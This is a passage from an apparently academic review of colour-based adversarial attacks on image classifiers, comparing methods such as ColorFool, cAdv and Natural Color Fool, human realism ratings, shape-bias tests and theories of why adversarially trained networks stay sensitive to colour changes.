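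Longer searches might lower all of these figures. When Laidlaw and Feizi used 100 gradient steps instead of 300, the TRADES network scored 64.8% under the CIELUV attack and 29.0% under the combined one.

### Recolourings meant to look natural

Large colour shifts can produce green skies and purple grass. Three other methods allow large changes but try to keep the colours believable.

ColorFool, the attack from Shamsabadi and colleagues, keeps lightness and the colours of people fixed. It limits sky and water to the green and blue sides of the Lab axes, and vegetation to the green and yellow sides. A wall or a curtain may become any colour. The attacker draws random colour shifts and gradually scales them up with each trial, so that smaller changes are tried first.

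*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) describes cAdv, an attack built on a neural network that colours black-and-white photographs. The attack keeps the lightness of the original image, discards its colours and uses the network to add new ones. The network accepts "hints", which are colours at particular points. The attacker starts with 50 hints from the original image, then uses gradients to adjust the hints and their positions until the classifier makes the desired error.

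The positions of the hints determine which colours stay close to the original. For each pixel, the colouring network gives a probability for every possible colour. Roads are nearly always grey, so the probabilities for a road pixel concentrate on a few colours, while an umbrella could be almost any colour. The attack divides the image into eight groups of similar colours and takes its hints from the most predictable groups. Taking hints from more groups makes the colours more realistic but leaves less freedom to fool the classifier.

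In a looser version of the attack, Bhattad and colleagues let the attacker alter the colouring network. Images pushed towards the label "golf cart" took on a green tint, like the grass in most photographs of golf carts. When they pushed a photograph of a car towards "tench", a fish, the road turned blue. This suggests that the standard classifiers under attack linked certain colours with certain classes. The researchers also suspect that cAdv exploits edges where the colour changes but the brightness does not, which are rare in photographs.

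Natural Color Fool, by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), takes its colours from real photographs. A segmentation network first labels the regions of an image, such as car or mountain. For each kind of region, the attacker picks one of 20 typical sets of colours found in other photographs of the same thing. These are blended in proportion to the area of each region, which gives a target mean μ′ and a target spread of colours. One formula then recolours every pixel:

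$$x'_p = M(x_p - \mu) + \mu'$$

Here μ is the image's original mean colour, and M is a 3 × 3 matrix that matches the image's spread of colours to the target. The attacker tries 50 random targets, keeps the most damaging one and fine-tunes M with gradients. The attacker repeats this procedure ten times and uses the best result.

Natural Color Fool applies the same formula to every pixel, so it is a functional attack in Laidlaw and Feizi's sense, but it does not tightly limit how far each colour can move. It works in Lab but does not hold lightness fixed, so it can change brightness contrast as well as hue. Using one formula for the whole image also prevents it from matching each object's target colours exactly.

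### How robust networks fared against these methods

Shamsabadi and colleagues used ColorFool to search for colour changes that fooled their CIFAR-10 networks. It fooled the standard ResNet-110 on 99.4% of images and the version with adversarial training and the extra loss on 99.9%. The training didn't help in this test, but both rates are too close to 100% to tell whether it did harm.

Bhattad and colleagues made cAdv images with a standard ResNet-50 and tested them on other networks, rather than attacking a robust network directly. Depending on the settings, a robust ResNet-152 misclassified between 10% and 19% of the images, and a standard ResNet-152 between 7% and 17%. Norm-bounded attacks transferred much less well, fooling either network on less than 2% of images.

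Yuan and colleagues compared Natural Color Fool with five other colour attacks in the same way, using 1,000 ImageNet-style images and a standard Inception-v3 network as the stand-in. One of the five, ACE, adjusts each colour channel separately with a simple filter. The networks' error rates already differed widely on the original images, from 7.5% for the standard ResNet-50 to 29.2% for the robust ResNet-152. The table therefore shows how far each attack reduced the number of correct answers, calculated from the reported error rates.

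| Attack | Standard ResNet-50 | Standard ResNet-18 | Robust ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReColorAdv | 9% | 12% | 5% |
| ACE | 9% | 15% | 10% |
| cAdv | 14% | 20% | 19% |
| ColorFool | 19% | 29% | 40% |
| Hue and saturation search | 31% | 40% | 37% |
| Natural Color Fool | 43% | 50% | 45% |

The robust network did better than both standard networks only against ReColorAdv, which tightly limits how much each colour can change. It had no clear advantage against the other attacks, and ColorFool was more effective against it than against either standard network. This is some evidence that adversarial training protects against small colour changes but not large ones, although ACE also makes fairly small changes.

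The comparison depends on the choice of standard network, however. The robust network looks worse than ResNet-50 against five of the six attacks, but about the same as or better than ResNet-18 against all but ColorFool. A standard ResNet-152 would have been a fairer match. Transferred images are also a milder test than the worst case, because the attacker never searched for the robust network's own weaknesses.

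Fazlija and colleagues searched for colour changes that would fool their robust ResNet-50. cAdv fooled it on 30.8% of images and Natural Color Fool on 92.2%. Since the network had labelled all the originals correctly, its accuracy under Natural Color Fool was 7.8%, even on images chosen for being easy. They did not run the same searches against a standard ResNet-50, so the experiment shows that a robust network can fail badly, but not whether adversarial training made it more or less vulnerable.

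The study also covered three attacks based on diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators. These attacks alter edges, textures and backgrounds as well as colours, so their success rates cannot be attributed to colour alone.

### Human ratings of the recoloured images

Shamsabadi and colleagues scored naturalness with NIMA, a neural network that predicts how people would rate a photograph's quality, as did Yuan and colleagues. NIMA is a poor test of whether colours look natural. For ImageNet images altered to fool a standard ResNet-50, ColorFool scored 5.24, and the originals scored 5.23. A version of ColorFool without any of the natural colour ranges also scored 5.24, although Shamsabadi and colleagues themselves describe its colours as unrealistic.

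Bhattad and colleagues showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, an original image and its altered version for three seconds and asked which looked more realistic. If the workers could not tell the difference, they would pick the altered image half the time. The workers picked cAdv images 42.7% of the time when the hints came from one colour group and 47.3% when they came from four. The images looked nearly natural at a glance, but they had been made to fool a standard network.

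Fazlija and colleagues got a very different result with images that had fooled their robust ResNet-50. Each of 196 people who had passed a colour-blindness test rated 50 original and 50 altered images on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real").

| Attack | Success against the robust network | Mean rating, altered images | Mean rating, originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation search | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 |
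| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 |
| Natural Color Fool | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 |

The researchers had decided to treat two groups of images as equally real if their mean ratings differed by no more than 0.2. The gaps were between 2.0 and 2.7. Natural Color Fool, the most successful of the three attacks, was also the easiest to spot. Yet it had the best combined score on eight automatic measures of image quality among all six attacks in the study, including those based on diffusion models.

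cAdv may have done so much worse here than on Mechanical Turk for several reasons. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that fooling a robust network may take more conspicuous changes. Their participants also had unlimited time and were told to count unusual colouring as a modification. Showing the same people cAdv images made against robust and non-robust networks would separate these explanations, but nobody has done this.

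An image with a low realism rating may still have kept its content, because a person can be certain that someone has recoloured a photograph of a lizard and still see a lizard. Fazlija and colleagues' definition of a successful attack requires the human label to stay the same, but their participants rated only how modified each image looked.

Other classifiers still labelled most of the images correctly, which is some indirect evidence that the objects remained recognisable. A standard ResNet-50 correctly labelled 95.3% of the hue and saturation images that had fooled the robust network, 74.5% of the cAdv images and 65.6% of the Natural Color Fool images. A standard vision transformer correctly labelled 91.6% of the Natural Color Fool images. This doesn't mean the standard networks are more robust to colour changes in general, since the attacker had searched only for the robust network's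 errors.

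## Why a preference for shape does not protect against colour changes

Adversarial training makes networks favour an object's shape over its texture, according to the usual test of that preference. Recolouring leaves outlines where they were. Together, these two findings suggest a tempting argument:

1. Robust classifiers favour shape.
2. Recolouring leaves shape intact.
3. Therefore, recolouring should have little effect on robust classifiers.

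Results on other kinds of image change partly support the argument. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, trained a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ordinary photographs and photographs with altered textures. It became more accurate on 13 of 15 kinds of distortion, including noise, snow and fog, though it had trained on none of them. They reasoned that noise and weather easily spoil texture while shape stays fairly stable. A shape-based classifier might be able to ignore colour as well.

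The accuracy losses on recoloured images contradict the conclusion that a preference for shape protects against colour changes. The second premise is part of the problem, because a hue rotation can weaken the brightness contrast along an outline without moving it. The main problem, however, is that the conclusion does not follow from the premises.

### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos and colleagues measured shape preference with images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 images of textures, all of which four standard networks had labelled correctly. They merged objects with textures to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images across 16 categories, such as bear and bottle.

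They made the images by style transfer, which repaints one picture in the patterns of another. The method keeps the layout of the first picture and matches certain statistics of the second. If a_i(p) is the response of a network's i-th pattern detector at position p, the statistics are

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p a_i(p)\, a_j(p)$$

Each number measures how strongly two patterns occur together, summed over all positions. Summing discards where the patterns occur, which removes most of the information about shape. Information about colour remains because many of the pattern detectors respond to colour.

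The network then labels each image, and the researchers convert its answer to one of the 16 categories. For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts as a shape answer and "elephant" as a texture answer. The score is the share of shape answers among those two kinds:

$$S = \frac{n_{\text{shape}}}{n_{\text{shape}} + n_{\text{texture}}}$$

An answer of "clock" would match neither cue and be left out of the calculation. Ten people who took the test chose the shape in 95.9% of the remaining answers. The standard ResNet-50 did so in 22.1%, and the other three networks in 17.2% to 42.9%.

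Training can change the score greatly. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet training image in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer helped to identify the class. A ResNet-50 trained only on these stylised images scored 81%. The preference may not last, though. Chen and colleagues tested a version of this network after further training on ordinary ImageNet photographs, and it chose texture 79.7% of the time.

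### Shape scores of robust classifiers

Chen and colleagues gave the cue-conflict test to standard and robust versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet (another early convolutional network) and ResNet-50. The robust versions chose shape about 67% of the time on average, compared with about 25% for the standard ones. Of the 1,200 images, between 669 and 877 produced answers that counted, depending on the network, so each network's score excludes between 27% and 44% of the images.

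Kihara and colleagues found the same tendency in their robust ResNet-34. It scored 0.572, the highest of nine networks, while the standard network scored lowest, at 0.212.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a higher score doesn't necessarily mean better use of shape. A network that gives 200 shape answers and 600 texture answers scores 25%. If it stops recognising most of the textures and gives only 100 texture answers, but still gives 200 shape answers, its score rises to 67%.

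Chen and colleagues' robust networks gave fewer texture answers and more shape answers than the standard networks. If the reported percentages are shares of the answers that counted, each robust network gave at least 437 shape answers and each standard network at most 231. But the robust networks may not have become better at recognising shape. They had to choose among 16 categories, so a weaker response to texture can produce more shape answers without a stronger response to shape.

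Kim and colleagues built a benchmark that tests shape and texture separately, with only one of these cues in each image. It has ten classes that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglass, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. For each cue, the researchers averaged 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the network's ranking of all its possible labels. They calculated shape preference as the shape average divided by the sum of both averages.

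The shape preference of twelve adversarially trained ResNet-50s did not shift significantly on this benchmark (p = 0.489), although it shifted substantially on the cue-conflict images (p = 0.00005). Adversarial training did not make the networks better at recognising either cue.

This result casts doubt on the first premise without refuting it. Kim and colleagues assumed that adversarial training should not affect shape preference and took the lack of a shift as evidence that their benchmark works, so that result can't serve as independent evidence for the assumption. Their benchmark also never tests a network on an image in which two cues conflict. The safest reading of the first premise is only that robust classifiers classify by outline more often than standard classifiers do when outline and texture conflict.

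### Shape preference compared with accuracy in greyscale

Even in this narrow form, the premise would matter if networks with higher shape scores depended less on colour. The nine networks that Kihara and colleagues tested allow a direct check. Five of them learned at least partly by imitating a "teacher", another network that saw the same pictures. Some teachers saw them in greyscale, in pure black and white, or through an event camera. The last column shows each network's greyscale accuracy as a share of its clean accuracy.

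| Training | Shape score | Accuracy kept in greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.572 | 75% |
| Event-camera teacher only | 0.487 | 98% |
| Stylised and ordinary images | 0.428 | 87% |
| Labels and event-camera teacher | 0.375 | 93% |
| Labels and black-and-white teacher | 0.284 | 87% |
| Images with random noise | 0.258 | 85% |
| Labels and greyscale teacher | 0.251 | 93% |
| Labels and standard teacher | 0.214 | 84% |
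| Standard | 0.212 | 85% |

The robust network has the highest shape score, but it keeps the least accuracy in greyscale and loses the most under hue rotation. The network with a greyscale teacher has a shape score close to the standard network's but depends much less on colour.

The network trained on both stylised and ordinary images is the most surprising case. Style transfer replaces an image's colours as well as its texture, so many objects in its training images had false colours. Its shape score was double the standard network's, yet the two networks had almost the same accuracy on greyscale images (62.5% for both) and under hue rotation (62.3% and 61.8%). The stylised-image network started from a slightly lower clean accuracy, so it lost a little less. The stylised images may have helped so little because the other half of the training images were ordinary photographs, in which colour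 remained useful.

Among the eight networks without adversarial training, those with higher shape scores tend to be more accurate in greyscale. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two orders matched exactly, is 0.67. Predicting the robust network's accuracy from these eight would have given a bad result, and adding it reduces the correlation to 0.17. Eight networks are too few to establish a general trend, but the pattern among them may help to explain why the argument sounds right.

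Itazuri and colleagues found a similar combination in 2019. Their robust ResNet-50 classified 11.1% of stylised ImageNet images correctly, compared with 6.9% for the standard version, which suggests that it relied less on texture. But it did worse than the standard version on colour-reversed images.

### Where the inference fails

The cue-conflict test compares shape with texture and never varies colour on its own. When style transfer puts elephant skin on a cat, it transfers the elephant's grey as well as the wrinkles. Burgert and colleagues list this among their objections to the test, because the "texture" cue then mixes texture, colour and small pieces of shape.

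If colour comes with the texture, a network that answers "cat" has resisted the elephant's colour as well as its skin, which a defender of the argument could count in its favour. But the same network may still need the right colour in other images. Suppose a network scores each class by adding up to 3 points for the outline, 1 for texture and 1 for colour, then gives the label with the highest total.

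| Image | Possible label | Outline | Texture | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat with elephant skin | Cat | 3 | 0 | 0 | **3** |
| | Elephant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Red fire engine | Fire engine | 3 | 1 | 1 | **5** |
| | Garbage truck | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Fire engine recoloured green | Fire engine | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| | Garbage truck | 2.5 | 1 | 1 | **4.5** |

This imaginary network would choose shape in every cue-conflict image of this kind and score 100%. It would still mistake a green fire engine for a garbage truck. The two vehicles have such similar outlines that the network's choice between them depends on colour, even though it gives colour only a third as much weight as outline.

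The test could not reveal this weakness. Its 16 categories have very different outlines, whereas many ImageNet classes, including over a hundred breeds of dog, are similar in shape. The test would count both a fire engine and a garbage truck as "truck". Many of its categories, such as bottle, car, chair and clock, have no typical colour, so colour often adds little to the texture cue that competes with shape.

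A preference for shape over texture therefore describes only the relative weight of those two cues, and a classifier with that preference could still rely heavily on colour. To help separate the three cues, researchers could convert the 1,280 cue-conflict images to greyscale and count how many classifications change. They could also give each image the outline of one class, the texture of a second and the colours of a third.

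### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues measured how much networks rely on each cue by removing it and recording the loss of accuracy. They distinguish this reliance from preference. When cues conflict, a network may classify by one of them because it is conspicuous, yet classify ordinary photographs almost as well without it.

They applied four changes to 800 photographs in 16 categories:

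- To disrupt overall shape, they cut the photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- To disrupt local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel, they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- To reduce texture, they used a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly preserves strong edges.
- To remove colour, they converted the photograph to greyscale.

The table shows how much of the original accuracy people and several networks kept. The second ResNet-50 was trained for longer, using a more modern recipe with more varied image alterations. EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 are convolutional networks designed to need little computation.

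| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

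Removing local shape reduced the standard ResNet-50's performance far more than removing texture did, although the same design shows a strong texture bias in the cue-conflict test. Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks have no built-in bias towards texture. CLIP's results were the closest to people's overall.

EfficientNet and MobileNetV3 depend on local shape to about the same degree, but MobileNetV3 lost much more accuracy without colour. A model that depends strongly on shape can therefore depend either weakly or moderately on colour.

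Colour can matter even when it is nearly useless alone. In another experiment, Burgert and colleagues removed two cues at once from several collections of photographs. Networks did best when only shape remained and lost almost all their accuracy when only colour remained. But a standard ResNet-50 relied more on colour than on texture in 22.4% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

The method is imperfect because no filter removes one cue completely without affecting the others, and shuffling adds artificial edges between the pieces. To test the effect of these edges, Burgert and colleagues drew the lines of an 8 × 8 grid over intact photographs. The standard ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 6.9% after shuffling, so the lines reduce accuracy considerably but don't explain the whole loss.

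Burgert and colleagues did not test adversarially trained networks, but Chen and colleagues ran comparable tests on robust networks, using only images that both the standard and robust versions of a network had originally labelled correctly. Each pair of numbers gives the standard network's result first, then the robust network's. The shuffled images used 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids.

| Design | Shape answers, cue-conflict test | Accuracy, shuffled pieces | Accuracy, altered saturation |
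|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 26.4% / 65.3% | 34.6% / 16.9% | 34.2% / 22.2% |
| GoogLeNet | 25.1% / 65.6% | 49.7% / 31.2% | 61.3% / 35.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.2% / 70.4% | 58.0% / 34.5% | 62.4% / 42.6% |

All three robust networks preferred shape and lost more accuracy than their standard versions when shuffling disrupted it. They also lost more when only the saturation changed. A network can therefore depend more on shape than its standard version does and still be more vulnerable to a colour change.

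Extreme saturation can erase boundaries between similar colours, so the saturation result does not reflect reliance on colour alone. The robust networks also did badly under other changes to the whole image, such as fog, where the robust ResNet-50 scored 3.7% and the standard one 64.5%. This wider weakness may explain part of the loss under altered saturation.

### Conflicting results on images with only shape

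If robust classifiers have become better at recognising shape, they should do well on images that contain little besides shape. Chen and colleagues found that they do, but Kihara and colleagues found the opposite on most of their tests.

| Images | Chen: standard ResNet-50 | Chen: robust ResNet-50 | Kihara: standard ResNet-34 | Kihara: robust ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 17.0% | 53.9% | 41.4% | 29.8% |
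| Silhouettes | 4.0% | 22.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Stylised | 10.7% | 15.6% | – | – |
| Sketches | – | – | 23.7% | 21.3% |
| Edge maps | – | – | 10.8% | 4.4% |

"Black and white" here means that every pixel is either black or white. The edge maps are thin white lines that a standard algorithm, the Canny detector, draws wherever brightness changes sharply.

Chen and colleagues' other two networks, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, mostly show the same pattern as their ResNet-50, but more weakly. On black-and-white images, robust AlexNet scored 15 points higher than standard AlexNet, while robust GoogLeNet scored only 1 point higher than standard GoogLeNet. On stylised images, robust GoogLeNet scored slightly lower than the standard version, at 12.5% against 13.7%, although the paper describes the robust networks as consistently better.

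The two studies used different sets of test images. Kihara and colleagues used the whole ImageNet validation set, which puts the robust network at a disadvantage because its clean accuracy is lower. Dividing each result by clean accuracy removes the difference between the networks on sketches, where both come to about 32%, but not on black-and-white images (56% for the standard network and 45% for the robust one) or edge maps (15% and 7%).

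The choice of images also cannot explain Chen and colleagues' large gap on black-and-white images. On the 27,343 photographs that both the standard and robust versions of ResNet-50 had originally labelled correctly, the robust version got about 10,100 more right in black and white. The standard version had correctly labelled only about 10,700 other original photographs. To close the gap on the full validation set, it would have to recognise nearly all of these in black and white while the robust version recognised none. That is very unlikely, because the standard version recognised only 17% of the easier photographs in black and white.

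How the black-and-white images were made probably matters more. Chen and colleagues used Potrace, which redraws the boundaries between black and white as smooth curves. Kihara and colleagues instead picked a brightness threshold for each photograph and left the resulting pixels as they were, so their images may keep specks and jagged patterns that a standard network can use as texture. This would fit the results, because the two robust networks kept fairly similar shares of their accuracy (54% and 45%), while the standard networks kept very different shares (17% and 56%). However, the standard GoogLeNet classified 43.5% of its traced images correctly, so tracing does not make every standard network fail.

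Training is another possible cause. Kihara and colleagues used RandAugment only for the standard network, and its colour and contrast changes could have prepared that network for black-and-white images. Their ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 also allows changes to a 224 × 224 image with an ℓ2 norm of up to about 12, four times Chen and colleagues' budget. Neither study varied the budget while keeping everything else the same.

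The silhouette results may not conflict, because the two studies scored them very differently. Chen and colleagues used only images from 16 broad categories and accepted any label within the right category, such as "sandpiper" for a bird. Kihara and colleagues required the exact class out of 1,000, though even a person could seldom tell two similar breeds of dog apart by their silhouettes. Both networks scored 3.3%, so that test was too hard to show whether either was better at recognising shape.

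Chen and colleagues have no edge-map result to compare. Thin lines may be a poor test of the way robust networks use shape. Itazuri and colleagues repeatedly applied a median filter, which removes fine detail but keeps strong edges, and their robust networks overtook the standard ones as the filtering increased. Networks that rely on bold contours could struggle with lines one pixel wide. Geirhos and colleagues raised the broader problem that networks often fail on drawings, whatever cues they normally use, because drawings look so unlike the photographs they were trained on.

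The shape score was a poor guide to these results. Among Kihara and colleagues' nine networks, the robust one had the highest shape score and the lowest accuracy on sketches, black-and-white images and edge maps. The network trained on stylised and ordinary images had a lower shape score but was the most accurate on all three, with 25.8% accuracy on edge maps compared with 4.4% for the robust network. Part of its advantage may come from training on pictures that resemble paintings.

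Running the networks from both studies on both sets of black-and-white images would show how much of the disagreement comes from the images. Training a standard and a robust network with the same image alterations, and repeating this at several budgets, would test the remaining explanations.

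## How adversarial training can leave a classifier dependent on colour

Adversarial training encourages a network to rely on colour. An attacker confined to a norm ball can erase faint, fine-grained patterns but can hardly alter the average colour of an image. A network that must give the right label everywhere in the ball can therefore use colour safely. This reliance lowers its accuracy only when someone recolours the image by more than the ball allows. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but whether this reliance explains the measured losses on recoloured images is much less certain, because the direct evidence is thin and other explanations fit some of the same results.

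### How far an attacker can shift the average colour

Take one colour channel of a 224 × 224 image, with n = 50,176 values between 0 and 1. If an attacker changes the i-th value by δ_i, the channel's mean changes by the average of all the δ_i. Under an ℓ2 budget, the mean moves furthest if the attacker spends the whole budget on this channel and changes every pixel equally:

$$\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i\right| \;\le\; \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}} \;\le\; \frac{3}{224} \approx 0.013$$

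This is about 3.4 steps out of 255. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the mean can move by at most 8 steps, or 0.031.

Rotating the hue of a uniform (200, 50, 50) image by 120° lowers its mean red value by 150 steps, or 0.588 on a 0–1 scale. That is 44 times the ℓ2 limit and 19 times the ℓ∞ limit.

Few photographs are uniformly red, but a hue rotation also moves duller ones beyond both limits. Suppose an image's mean red, green and blue values equal the ImageNet averages of 124, 116 and 104. A 120° rotation replaces each pixel's red value with its blue value, so the red mean falls from 124 to 104. This drop of 20 is almost six times the ℓ2 limit and two and a half times the ℓ∞ limit.

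The same reasoning applies to parts of an image. If the attacker uses the whole ℓ2 budget on one channel of a square k pixels wide, that channel's mean over the square can change by 3/k.

| Region | Largest shift, ℓ2 budget of 3 | Largest shift, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.013 | 0.031 |
| 56 × 56 square | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| 14 × 14 square | 0.214 | 0.031 |
| One pixel | 1 (the full range) | 0.031 |

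An attacker who shifts all sixteen 56 × 56 squares at once can again shift each by only 0.013. A coarse layout of colours, such as blue above green, is therefore nearly as safe a cue as the overall average colour.

A cue can be vulnerable even when it is averaged over many pixels. For example, an attacker can change the strength of a faint checkerboard, in which alternate pixels are slightly lighter and darker, by the same 0.013 or 0.031. But average colour often differs between photographs by much more than that, while fine patterns tend to be weak. Kihara and colleagues found that in ImageNet photographs, the power of a pattern (its squared strength) is roughly inversely proportional to its spatial frequency raised to the power 2.46. A pattern ten times finer therefore has about 1/290 of the power and 1/17 of the strength. An attacker with a small budget can erase the fine pattern but only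 slightly change the coarse one.

### A feature is robust only to specified changes

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, gave a formal version of this distinction. They consider two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if some of the correlation survives the worst allowed change:

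$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Here Δ(x) is the set of changes the attacker may make to x.

If a channel mean has standard deviation σ across images and an attacker can shift it by c, the scaled feature moves by c/σ and its correlation with the label falls from ρ to ρ − c/σ. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a channel mean and a checkerboard pattern both have ρ = 0.3, but that σ is 0.15 for the mean and 0.01 for the pattern. An ℓ2 budget of 3 lets the attacker shift either one by about 0.0134. The mean's correlation falls to 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21, while the pattern's falls to 0.3 − 1.34 = −1.04, so the attacker can make the pattern point to the wrong class. Ordinary training would use both features, while adversarial training would favour the mean.

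If Δ(x) also included hue rotations, the channel mean could lose its robustness. A shift of 0.588 is nearly four of these standard deviations.

Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks learn fragile features and that avoiding them produces robustness. For each CIFAR-10 training image, they took another image at random and altered it until a robust network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the first image. A new network trained on the altered images, without adversarial training, was accurate on normal test images and withstood attacks fairly well. When they repeated the procedure with a standard network in place of the robust one, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

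In another experiment, they perturbed images slightly so that a standard network assigned them to a different class, then used that class as the training label. These images look mislabelled to a person. A network trained on them still did well on ordinary test images, so the small perturbations must have carried patterns that help predict the class.

These experiments support the claim that adversarial training makes a network rely less on fragile cues, but none of them measured colour, so they don't show that the network then relies on colour instead. The claim about fragile cues is also incomplete. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) points out that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one network's weights rather than useful patterns in the data, a possibility that Ilyas and colleagues had also left open.

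### Theories of reliance on misleading cues

A robust feature can still mislead a classifier. The blue around a ship helps to identify ships in training photographs, but a classifier that relies on it may fail to recognise a ship on a brown river. Researchers call such a cue "spurious", in contrast to the "core" features that determine the right answer.

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed a linear model that predicts a number from core and spurious features. With weights θ and an ℓp budget of ε, its loss under attack is

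$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1 \sigma_\theta + \varepsilon \|\theta\|_q\big)^2, \qquad \frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{q}=1$$

Here σ_θ is the typical prediction error without an attack, and c₁ and c₂ are constants of about 0.80 and 0.36. The attacker can move the prediction by up to ε‖θ‖_q, so adversarial training favours weights with a small q-norm.

Under an ℓ2 attack, q is also 2. Suppose shape and colour predict the label equally well in training. Putting a weight of 1 on shape alone gives a norm of 1, while putting ½ on each gives 0.71. An attack can therefore shift the classifier's output 29% less when it uses both cues, even if colour is spurious.

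Under an ℓ∞ attack, q is 1 and the norm is the sum of the absolute weights. This sum is 1 in both cases, so spreading the weight doesn't reduce the attacker's reach. But if the colour values are three times as large as the shape values, a weight of ⅓ on colour alone is enough, and the attacker's reach falls by two-thirds. Consistent with this, Moayeri and colleagues found that ℓ2 training raised reliance on spurious features in general, while ℓ∞ training did so only when those features had a larger scale than the core ones. Average colour has the larger scale when the core feature is a faint texture.

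In tests on five image benchmarks, twenty adversarially trained networks relied on backgrounds more than standard networks did, especially after ℓ2 adversarial training. These tests don't isolate reliance on colour, because backgrounds have other features too. The grass behind a cow, for example, is green but also has a texture and a typical place in the picture.

A more recent analysis qualifies this result. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, trained a linear classifier on synthetic data, perturbed the data to mislead that classifier, and trained a second classifier on the perturbed data. When the spurious feature was moderately correlated with the label, ℓ∞ perturbations often reduced the second classifier's reliance on it. This also happened when the correlation was strong if the core feature separated the classes more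 clearly. Ordinary adversarial training on the same kind of data gave similar results.

The two analyses have opposing implications for colour. Average colour has a large scale, which should make it useful to a classifier under attack, but it separates most classes poorly, which should make it less useful than a good core feature. In theory, adversarial training could therefore increase a classifier's reliance on colour, but it wouldn't necessarily do so.

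### Coarse and fine patterns

The mean of a channel is its zero-frequency component, the part that does not vary across the image. Coarse patches of colour have low spatial frequencies, while fine textures and pixel noise have high ones. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues proposed in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) that adversarial training makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones.

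Their clearest test used random noise limited to chosen frequencies. They drew separate noise for the red, green and blue channels of CIFAR-10 images and fixed its ℓ2 norm at 8, which is 16 times the usual limit. When they kept only the lowest frequencies, the noise went through at most about one cycle across the image, so it was a smooth, uneven tint. The adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors on these images as the standard one. It did far better than the standard network on images with high-frequency noise.

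This test is the closest in the paper to recolouring. Unlike a hue rotation, it also lightens and darkens parts of the image, but it supports the idea that robust networks are unusually sensitive to broad changes in colour and light.

Attacks on the two kinds of network differed in the same way. PGD perturbations against the standard network had relatively more high-frequency content than natural images. Those against the adversarially trained network were concentrated in low frequencies, much like natural images, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses are to low-frequency changes.

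Coarse colour can also carry a lot of information about the class. Yin and colleagues trained and tested networks on ImageNet images that kept only their lowest frequencies. The images looked like blobs of colour, yet the networks classified more than 30% of them correctly.

But frequency alone is a poor predictor of the effects of particular changes. The table compares the accuracy that a standard network and an adversarially trained one lose on altered CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five levels of severity. Losses are in percentage points, relative to each network's accuracy on clean images.

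| Images | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Standard loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.3 | 87.3 | – | – |
| Brightened | 94.9 | 87.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Lower contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 6.3 | 14.6 |

All three changes mainly affect low frequencies, so the account predicts that each will cause a larger loss for the robust network, but only fog did. Brightening hardly affected the robust network, although it shifts the average of every channel.

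Yin and colleagues found another exception when they trained a network on images with random noise whose frequencies matched those of fog. The network withstood low-frequency perturbations better but did worse on actual fog. At the highest severity, its accuracy was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the standard network. They suggest that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images depend so heavily on low frequencies. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo later found, in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), that the frequencies a network is sensitive to also depend on its dataset and architecture.

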